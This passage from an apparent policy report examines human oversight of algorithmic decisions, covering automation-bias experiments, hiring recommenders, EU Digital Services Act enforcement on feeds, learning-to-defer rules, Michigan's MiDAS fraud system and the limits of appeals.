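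People check algorithms less well under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the AI's advice more influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took extra effort. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* raises a similar concern about Catalonia's prison risk tool, whose users simply press one button to confirm a rating or another to change it.

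More effort doesn't always lead to better decisions. The Zurich students changed most of the recommendations and made them worse. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

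There is less evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with it, and Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions. But the students in Zurich and the professionals in Italy and Germany could all earn more by choosing well, and this did not make them good at using advice. Financial incentives are only one kind of accountability, and having to justify a decision to the person it affects might work differently. A recruiter who answers only to her employer may become more careful about the employer's interests but not about discrimination.

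### From the laboratory to the office

Mistakes in experiments, such as a student in Zurich misjudging a maths score, don't have serious consequences like someone losing their home. These low stakes may make participants careless, especially on websites that pay people to complete many small tasks quickly. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks from their own field, while most of the other nine used people with little knowledge of the task or interest in it. The radiologists are an important exception because they were experts but still followed wrong advice about images like those they read at work.

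Higher stakes could also make people less willing to disagree with an algorithm. A doctor who overrules an AI and is wrong may have to explain herself to a patient's family, so agreeing with it may feel safer. Bail judges facing re-election responded similarly to recommendations.

The experiments are also short. According to Berger and colleagues, a typical one lasted a single session with 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Real reviewers have months to learn where a system goes wrong, so the experiments may underestimate their performance. But months of checking can also wear people down, and the tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for a semester disliked the repetitiveness most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills needed to check it, an effect that a single-session experiment cannot detect.

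Researchers also choose unusually high error rates, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases to observe enough mistakes. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the results directly to practice because of this error rate and because the AI was simulated. In the Nottingham experiment, the tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, and 40 of the 60 women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

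The system's error rate could change the results a great deal. If the very experienced radiologists used a system that was wrong in only 5 cases out of 100 and kept the same habits, they would end up with about 20 errors instead of 5, mostly from changing correct suggestions. But their habits would probably change, because people who rarely see a system fail have less reason to doubt it. They might then change fewer of its correct suggestions and miss more of its errors.

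## Human oversight of recommender systems

A reviewer who checks a score has the file in front of her, but a recruiter who opens a ranked list never sees most of the people on it because she stops reading long before the end. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, gives the example of a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and presents a shortlist of ten, all of whom the hiring manager invites after a glance. Suppose 20 of the 500 applicants are excellent and eight of those are on the shortlist. The manager could find the two weaker candidates by reading the ten CVs carefully, but she would have to read the other 490 to find the 12 excellent applicants who are missing.

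The welfare office has a similar problem with its unflagged applications, but its manager chose a threshold of 70, which anyone can look up. The cut-off on a ranked list is wherever the reader stops reading, so it varies with her workload and nobody records it. An applicant's position also depends on who else applied, so she can drop from tenth to fortieth without any change in her file. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) therefore follows earlier work by Singh and Joachims in examining whether a ranking distributes exposure fairly, where exposure means the attention a position tends to attract.

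### What a higher position is worth

Employers may prefer candidates at the top of a list simply because better candidates rank higher. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of position from that of quality in an online labour market that let applicants bid for a place at the top. The platform randomly varied whether employers saw these boosted applications. Boosting raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 40.8 per cent. The higher position accounted for about four-fifths of that increase, making an applicant about a third more likely to be hired, and the rest came from what the boost signalled to the employer.

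Ordinary usage records are a poor guide to how much an item's position affects users' choices. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a company that randomised some of its search results. Customers contacted professionals near the top more often, but the difference was much smaller than the company had estimated from its earlier data, presumably because better professionals had already been ranked near the top. The randomisation had small effects on the number of contacts and matches, so other companies could probably try it without much harm to their business.

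### The applicants nobody reviews

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) talked to over 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and selected people. But the ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, according to its *Meaningful human involvement*.

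In one case study by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recruitment software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review them all, but he concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one. The same hiring round therefore combines human decisions for successful applicants with automated decisions for unsuccessful ones. The employers volunteered to take part and the ICO did not audit them, so its findings do not show how common this is.

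According to the ICO, employers can either review every candidate meaningfully or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards, including a way to contest the result. Meaningful review may take a lot of time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. At ten minutes each, reading them would take almost 1,700 hours. At 31 seconds each, the median time recruiters spent on a CV in one study of software hiring, it would take 86 hours, but the review would hardly be meaningful. Many employers would do better to admit that the software rejects people. However, an applicant will find it difficult to contest a rejection if she does not know where she ranked or whom the manager preferred.

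### Can recruiters correct a biased list?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for various jobs. The researchers used work histories that other people had rated about equally good, and indicated race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. Participants who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Some participants followed recommendations they thought were poor.

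The recruiters and bankers in the Italian and German experiment were much less compliant. One reason may be that Wilson's candidates were so similar that participants had no grounds to object. Accepting a suggestion between two equally good candidates is reasonable in any one case, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many lists. Participants could see all five CVs, whereas a recruiter with 500 applicants sees much less of what the software passed over.

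Evidence from a real recruitment agency is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs, with names, photos and gender hidden. Recruiters could check these recommendations before searching the database themselves, or skip them. The table gives women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

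| Group of candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the list after a recruiter checked it | 0.79 |
| Contacted through manual search, where the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted through manual search, after the recruiter checked the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters who checked the list and then searched contacted women at 0.85 times the rate of men overall. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produce the fairest result. That is uncertain because recruiters chose which lists to check, partly according to how hard the vacancy looked. The comparison between 0.79 and 0.88 is more reliable because both figures come from the same vacancies. It suggests that recruiters do more to correct a skewed list when they can search outside it than when they can only choose from it. The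 ratios also depend on which jobs employers advertised, since a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower them without any bias. However, men had the advantage in 85 per cent of job categories.

Recruiters may not realise that they need to check candidate lists for skew. In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), several participants objected to hypothetical skewed lists and others tried to justify them, but no recruiter considered whether they would notice such a list on their own. Outside checks are also recent. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had independently studied the search tool LinkedIn offers recruiters before.

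### Letting recruiters see more of the rejected

An employer could move under-represented candidates up a recommender's list. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) simulated this with data from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. Employers generally selected under-represented candidates more often, but the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles, and a higher position does not help a woman much if the employer has already decided to hire a man.

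The employer could also read a random sample of the rejected CVs. In the example with 500 applicants, a sample of 50 would contain about one of the 12 excellent candidates the software missed. This is an inefficient way to fill one vacancy, but over 20 similar vacancies the employer would find about 24 such candidates and could see what they had in common.

Software can also direct recruiters to the candidates about whom it has the least data. A firm never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done, the same selective labels problem that affects bail decisions. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) presents a model that ranks applicants by the highest reasonable estimate of their chance of being hired. Suppose one applicant's estimated chance is 30 per cent, give or take 5 points, and another's is 25 per cent, give or take 20. A standard model ranks the first applicant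 higher, but an exploring model ranks the second higher, because that applicant's chance could be as high as 45 per cent, and is then updated with the result.

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the records of a large US company.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
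| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model would have led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one, but it would have selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. These figures are estimates because the company used neither model, and the researchers had to infer how applicants it never interviewed would have done. Hiring also depended on whether the company's own interviewers liked the applicant, so using hires to measure quality builds in any prejudice those interviewers had.

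*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that keeps the recruiter more involved. Next to the usual ranked list, it shows a second table of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain, since her judgement is most likely to help with these. She can change how many appear, which keeps the number of extra CVs manageable.

### Public feeds

People cannot review every item in a social media feed the way a recruiter can review candidates. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recorded the 196 million items that participants in their experiment saw in six months. A person who spent five seconds on each item would need about 150 working years to review them all. People can instead control what the ranking is optimized for, such as clicks or time spent watching. They can also test changes before releasing them, monitor the results and deal with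 complaints.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require the same platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal products or harm to minors, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute to them.

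Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), users can complain when a platform removes a post or reduces its visibility for breaking the rules. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This is the closest the DSA comes to requiring a human in the loop, but it does not cover an ordinary low ranking. If a recommender system shows a post to nobody because it predicts that few people will click, the author has no decision to complain about and probably never finds out.

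### Fines and preliminary findings

The first DSA fine, €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and had little to do with ranking. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each badge application, which the European Commission thought too short to verify anyone's identity.

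The EU fined two online marketplaces in 2026, Temu €200 million in May and AliExpress €550 million in July, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. AliExpress had not properly assessed how its recommender and advertising systems could spread illegal products. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that in the Commission's tests, the site recommended or advertised many such products before removing them. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* adds that AliExpress had ignored the mismatch between its number of moderators and their workload. The company called the fine disproportionate and said its risk management system was sound.

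The Commission has also examined the design of feeds. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that in February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok features such as infinite scroll broke the DSA, and said that the company should also adapt its recommender system. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports a July finding that Instagram and Facebook broke the DSA through addictive features, including personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains another preliminary view on TikTok, reached on 6 November. The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, for example, the more of them the feed recommends, which the Commission considers dangerous for minors and vulnerable adults. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the Commission wants TikTok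 to redesign the feed. TikTok rejects the findings and could still change the Commission's mind. If it fails, it faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Experiments that change the ranking

Stray and colleagues tested the effects of redesigning social media feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some kept the normal ranking, and the others received one of five alternatives. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and lower if they contained insults or outrage. Another added news from reliable sources with varied political leanings.

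On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two main parties by 0.027 standard deviations. When people rated their feelings towards each party from 0 to 100, the gap between their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points. This change is small, although the researchers compare it to two and a half years of the long-term rise in US polarization. They found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

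The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so one could easily have reached statistical significance by chance. A similar result makes that less likely: Stray and colleagues report an experiment by Piccardi and others in which demoting hostile political posts on X for ten days reduced the same gap by 2.1 points. The new experiment may understate what a platform could do, because the extension did not work on phones and could not change what other people posted.

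Switching off personalisation seems to do little to reduce polarization. Earlier studies with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no effect on polarization, and a 2026 study of X's feed by Gauthier and others found none either. A chronological feed is an obvious way to provide the option without profiling that the Digital Services Act requires. The option gives users a choice and protects their privacy, but these results are a reason not to expect it to reduce hostility between them. However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports laboratory evidence that rankings combining personalisation with a reward for engagement increased polarization compared with a neutral ranking.

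### Review by the crowd

Community Notes, a system on X, has volunteers review individual posts. They write corrections, called notes, and rate each other's. X displays a note only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The post stays up while volunteers rate the notes.

These notes reduce reposts once they appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites a study in which reposts dropped by nearly 50 per cent on posts with a note. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found a smaller effect on total reposts, which were 11 to 15 per cent lower after 48 hours, with no clear effect on the quarter of posts that had spread least beforehand. The two results are compatible, since if a post gets 70 per cent of its reposts before the note appears, halving the rest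 reduces the total by 15 per cent.

Delay is the main weakness. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours after being written to reach "helpful" status, and an average of 21.7 hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 30,000 notes on health, found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9 per cent of the notes.

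Requiring agreement causes some of this delay, but it also makes the notes harder for one political side to control. X could display notes sooner by asking for fewer ratings, at the risk of attaching wrong corrections to accurate posts. In the meantime, it could rank disputed posts lower so that fewer people see them.

### When a recommendation needs no human

Singapore's guidance would let an online shop recommend products without human involvement because customers can ignore bad recommendations. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, a leaflet from the country's data protection commission, applies this reasoning to food recommendations and mentions only one possible harm, that the customer is shown a product they do not need or want.

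A shopper can use her own judgement to reject a biscuit she dislikes, and she loses nothing by refusing it. Her judgement cannot protect her from a toy that contains a dangerous chemical but looks like any other toy. AliExpress also recommends products, and its customers could not have protected themselves by using their own judgement. Even food recommendations can be a problem, because a shop that learns from past purchases will recommend wine to people who buy a lot of it, including some who are trying to stop drinking and find the offer hard to ignore.

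The example also covers only the effects on the customer. A small bakery that the software never recommends may lose much of its income, and no customer will notice that it is missing from the recommendations.

Small effects matter more when they all favour the same outcome. Suppose a feed changes the vote of one user in 200, and 10 million users vote in an election between two candidates. If the 50,000 changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out and typically move the margin by a few hundred votes, but if they all favour one candidate, they move it by 100,000. Each voter would say the feed had hardly influenced her, and an assessor who graded the harm of a single recommendation would put it at the lowest level in both cases.

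A change with a small average effect can also have a larger effect at the extremes. Suppose hostility between parties followed a bell curve, and everyone's hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, the average that Stray and colleagues measured. The number of people more than three standard deviations above the original average would then fall by 8 to 9 per cent, or about 11,500 people among 100 million users. This is only an illustration, because Stray and colleagues did not show that everyone moved equally, and they found no change in support for violence.

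Feeds with such effects deserve a higher impact level, but a higher level usually means that a human makes the final decision, which makes no sense for a feed. Platforms should instead have to test major ranking changes on randomly chosen groups of users, let outside researchers check the results, and give someone the authority to change what the system rewards. Assessors will often misjudge the impact beforehand. Expert judges helped select the five alternative rankings, yet only two of the rankings significantly reduced polarization on their own, and few people would have predicted that users would spend more time on X.

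The DSA's threshold of 45 million users reduces this guesswork, because a regulator can count users before it knows how a feed affects them. But a popular grocery site may exceed the threshold while a small video app for teenagers with eating disorders stays below it. A better rule would also depend on what the system recommends, who uses it, and whether they can recognise a harmful suggestion in time to ignore it.

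## Intervening earlier in the handling of a case

The welfare office's reviewer usually looks at a case after the software has scored it and before the payment stops. A person could also act on the case at several other points.

| Moment | What a person can do | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the score | Correct the file, ask about a gap, form her own judgement | A score based on wrong data, or a judgement that starts from the score |
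| When the score appears | Compare it with the file and override it | A wrong recommendation becoming a decision |
| Before the decision takes effect | Warn the applicant and hear her answer | The missed payment |
| After it takes effect | Restore the payment quickly | A second missed payment |
| On appeal | Decide the case afresh and repay the arrears | A lasting debt or fraud record, but rarely an eviction already under way |

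The EDPS considers human oversight most important when someone can still act before an output takes effect. Within that period, earlier is not always better, because before the software has scored anything, the office has little reason to pick one of its 1,000 files over another. By the time of an appeal, the office knows who objects and why, but that person is already behind on rent.

### Judging first and seeing the score second

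Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. A caseworker who sees a fraud score of 85 may become suspicious of an unexplained bank transfer that she would have ignored in an unscored file. The obvious remedy is to have her record a judgement before she sees the score.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this as one kind of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people as they decide so that they think the case through. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave reasons, but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

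| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

The three forcing methods made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions, though they still did far worse in those cases than people who had no AI. Forcing did not significantly improve their overall results. The averages imply that they did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. The methods performed about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a half-minute delay.

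People who judge a case before seeing the algorithm's score may still change their judgement once they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. In the case where the AI contradicted the statements, 66 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. The first group then saw the assessment and were asked to confirm or change their answers, after which only 43 per cent were right. Few of them adopted the AI's verdict. Most of those who were wrong chose "medium" probability, as people might when two sources conflict. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting advantage from judging first.

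Professionals seem to hold on to their first answers more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The eight who gave their own answers first changed only 70 of the 10,560 after seeing the AI's. They accepted 65 per cent of the findings it flagged, while those who saw the flags from the start accepted 71 per cent.

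That independence seemed to help only when the AI was wrong. For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, those who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the others. Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in the study was wrong on about 6 per cent of all findings, whereas the welfare office's flags are wrong 40 per cent of the time. With so few participants, the differences could be due to chance, but an office should probably expect judging first to help more when its software is often wrong.

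Two recent papers also suggest that people tend to keep their first opinions. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews, and often had no effect when they came after. A small exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, a tendency that preserves bad first judgements as much as good ones.

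A reviewer's opinion can also anchor a language model's. In a randomised trial with 70 doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) compared a GPT-4 system that gave its opinion before the doctor's with one that gave it after. Doctors scored 85 per cent with the AI first and 82 per cent with it second, a difference that could be chance, although the AI-first group did clearly better on final diagnoses and next steps. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's 48 per cent of the time when it had received them and 3 per cent when it had not. An office that wants an independent second opinion from a language model should therefore generate it before the reviewer enters hers, and keep it hidden until she has.

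### What judging first costs

The extra time seems modest. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. The doctors in Everett's trial took about a minute longer per case when they went first, which was not a significant difference. Leaving out six participants who had not followed the instructions raised the difference to a minute and a half, on cases that took 10 to 12 minutes.

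Acceptance is a bigger problem. Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less when it protected them better from wrong suggestions. The method also worked best for people who enjoy mental effort. The radiologists who judged first rated the AI as less useful. Reviewers who dislike a step can defeat it, for example by typing "suspicious" for each of 50 files just to get to the scores.

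The welfare office's reviewer opens only flagged files, so even with the score hidden, she knows that it is at least 70. To make her judgement independent, the office would have to mix unflagged files into her pile. Adding 100 would double her work and turn up about one missed fraud. Adding 20 would add less work, but she would soon learn that most of her files are flagged.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

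An office can change which files a reviewer reads rather than how she reads each one. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its estimated chance of being right exceeds some limit, and leaves the remaining cases to someone else. Learning to defer, a later method, also accounts for how well that person is likely to do.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the basic rule, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970. For a particular case, let *M* be the expected loss from the model's answer, *P* the expected loss from the person's answer and *c* the cost of asking the person. The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. The model should defer if

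*M* > *P* + *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong decision about rent support does €1,000 of harm and a review costs €20.

| Applicant | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | *M* | *P* + *c* | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 25% | €400 | €270 | Reviewer |
| Ben | 40% | 39% | €400 | €410 | Model |
| Carla | 2% | 5% | €20 | €70 | Model |

Selective prediction would send both Ana's and Ben's cases to the reviewer, because the model's predictions for them are equally uncertain. The deferral rule sends only Ana's, because the reviewer can hardly do better than the model on Ben's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows that deferral becomes selective prediction if one assumes the same loss for every case handed over.

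The reviewer's advantage in Ana's case may come from information that isn't in the model's data. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who has a patient's medical records while the AI has only the chest X-ray. To learn where people have such an advantage, a developer needs cases with both a human decision and the true answer. Welfare offices and courts rarely have such cases because of the selective labels problem.

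The rule can be useful without being exact. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which covers models that pass cases on to other models, the penalty for sending a case to the wrong place is proportional to the gap between the two error rates. Sending Ben to the reviewer would therefore carry a small penalty, while sending Ana to the model would carry a large one.

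### Two minutes for everyone or twenty for a few

Deferral would help the welfare office mainly by concentrating the reviewer's time. Spending two minutes on each of 1,000 files takes as long as spending 20 minutes on each of 100. Suppose, again for illustration, that the 100 files for which the model's outputs are least certain contain 30 of its 50 errors. Suppose also that with 20 minutes per file instead of two, the reviewer catches 50 per cent of errors rather than 20 per cent, and still wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct outputs.

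| | 2 minutes on all 1,000 | 20 minutes on the 100 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | about 33 hours | about 33 hours |
| Errors in the files she reads | 50 | 30 |
| Errors she corrects | 10 | 15 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly overrides | about 48 | about 4 |
| Errors left in the office | about 88 | about 39 |

She corrects five more errors, but most of the improvement comes from her no longer reviewing 880 correct outputs, some of which she would have wrongly changed. Nobody reviews the other 20 errors, which the model made with high confidence.

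This office would correct more errors by reviewing the flagged files than by reviewing the uncertain ones. The 100 flagged files contain 40 errors, and the same 20-minute review would correct 20 of them, leaving about 33 errors overall. But all the corrected errors would be wrongful flags, while the uncertain files, with scores a little above or below 70, would probably include some missed frauds as well. Before choosing which files to review, the office should use closed cases to check where its errors are.

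A serious weakness of deferral is that it misses errors the software makes with confidence. If deferral replaced the review of flagged files, an honest applicant with a score of 97 would lose her payment without anyone reading her file. The office could avoid this by letting the software decide alone only when it proposes to pay. Staff would then review every proposed suspension before it took effect, along with any unflagged files the software was uncertain about.

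An office also cannot assume that software will pass on unusual cases by itself. The EDPS warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may continue unless someone has built in a way to hand over control. Soen and colleagues write that simple confidence rules can fail when the people receiving the cases are specialists or when new cases differ from those in the training data. A change in benefit law could create such a difference in the welfare office's cases, and the model's confidence scores might not fall.

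### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software could find people guilty of fraud without an employee examining the case. When a claim conflicted with an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software recorded fraud by default. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

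Some of the conflicts arose because the software could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March then appeared to have earned wages while claiming.

The state later reviewed these cases, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum*. Of 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which people had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. The agency probably did not divide the cases at random, so the gap does not reliably measure what the employees contributed. Still, the 44 per cent error rate shows that involving a person at some point in the process was far from enough.

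Two steps before collection would have helped. The first is a notice that people were likely to receive, such as a letter naming the employer, the weeks in question and the earnings the agency thought they had hidden. A worker accused because of the averaging could have answered with a single payslip. The second is a pause in which the agency collected nothing until an employee had read the answer or tried to reach someone who had not replied. Grant Bauserman, who led a lawsuit over the system, lost his tax refunds in June 2015, and the agency withdrew its accusation that autumn. With a pause, the agency would have withdrawn the accusation before taking his refunds.

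Neither change works well without the other. A longer wait doesn't help if the notice goes to an account the person no longer uses, and a clear letter does little for someone whose wages the agency is already taking.

A pause would have cost Michigan little, because many of the accusations there concerned benefits that the agency had paid long before. The welfare office, by contrast, would keep paying the people it suspects. Suppose rent support is €600 a month and the office delays each suspension by two weeks. It would pay an extra €18,000 to the 60 fraudulent applicants, some of which it may recover, and spare 40 honest households an interruption. That is at most €450 per honest household, which seems cheap if even a few of them would otherwise have lost their homes.

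American courts weigh similar factors in constitutional cases. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments, because the recipient may have nothing to live on in the meantime. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it did not require a hearing before the government ends disability benefits. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of an extra safeguard against the burden on the government. This test is close to the deferral rule, applied to a hearing. Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that MiDAS claimants could seek damages for due process violations, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

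### What affected people want from a human

A hearing before the decision takes effect is also close to what people ask for. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who rent their homes to holidaymakers about software Amsterdam had planned to use to find illegal rentals. Most were optimistic about using AI, particularly for a first screening. But eight valued officials for being able to correct its mistakes, and six objected that an AI system would not let them discuss the case or argue. Nearly all wanted the decision to rest on relevant facts and a clear statement of which rule they had broken.

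Yurrita and colleagues then asked 223 people to each judge one of several versions of the process. In some, software alone decided whether to send a warning letter. In others, it flagged properties and an official decided. Participants rated the process with an official as more competent, more well-meaning and more principled. Those who saw the decision-maker as competent and principled also tended to consider the process fair. Seeing the decision-maker as well-meaning made no significant difference once those two ratings were taken into account. Even with an official, the average rating for being well-meaning was slightly negative.

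Earlier experiments, including one by Yurrita, had found no clear benefit from adding a person, but in those the person mostly supervised the software. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may care whether the official actually makes the decision, which would fit the complaints about sham review. However, their participants were reading about a hypothetical case and could not tell how much time the official had. A city could gain the same goodwill with a reviewer who confirms everything, as long as people did not find out.

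Only three of the 21 interviewees asked about human involvement in building the system or defining its training data. Most thought of human intervention as someone correcting errors when the decision is made. If an agency only asks affected people what they want, it may hear little about the design and data choices that caused the errors.

### Why appeals catch so few errors

An appeal gives people much of what Yurrita's interviewees wanted, but most people never file one. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the treatment requests that private Medicare insurers refused in 2023. The insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered. In plans sold through the federal marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims.

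People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the 80 per cent reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals. Most of the errors could still be among the refusals that were never appealed. Out of 100 refusals in the Medicare plans, about 10 were reversed on appeal and 88 were never appealed. If only a quarter of those 88 were wrong, 22 patients went without treatment that the insurer should have approved.

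These are health insurance figures, and welfare applicants may behave differently. They have more at stake than someone disputing a small bill, but many also have less time, less money for advice and more reason to fear annoying the office they depend on. If the office's 40 wrongly suspended households appealed at the Medicare rate and every appeal succeeded, about five would get their payments back.

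An office can make appeals less dependent on persistence by continuing payments until the appeal deadline has passed and it has decided any appeal it receives. It could also phone everyone whose payments it is about to suspend and treat an objection on the call as an appeal. Applicants would then not need to find a form, and the office would hear from some people who would never have written.

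## Intervening earlier in the life of a system

An appeals officer can restore one household's payment, but she cannot change the rule that stopped it, so the rule stops the next household's payment too. By the time anyone reviews a case, other people have made the choices that determine how much the review can achieve.

| Choice | Example at the welfare office | Why a case reviewer cannot repair it |
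|---|---|---|
| Whether to automate | The city buys fraud software instead of hiring caseworkers | She can reject outputs, but they keep coming |
| What to predict | Recorded fraud stands in for actual fraud | She cannot make the score answer a different question |
| Which data to use | Past investigations concentrated on a few districts | Each flag looks reasonable by itself |
| Where to set the threshold | 70 instead of 50 | She never opens the files below it |
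| Whom to consult | Nobody asks tenants how their income varies | She learns of the problem one complaint at a time |
| What to trial | The office starts with real suspensions | The first errors have already cost someone a payment |
| When to stop | Nobody sets a limit on wrong flags | She has no authority to switch the software off |

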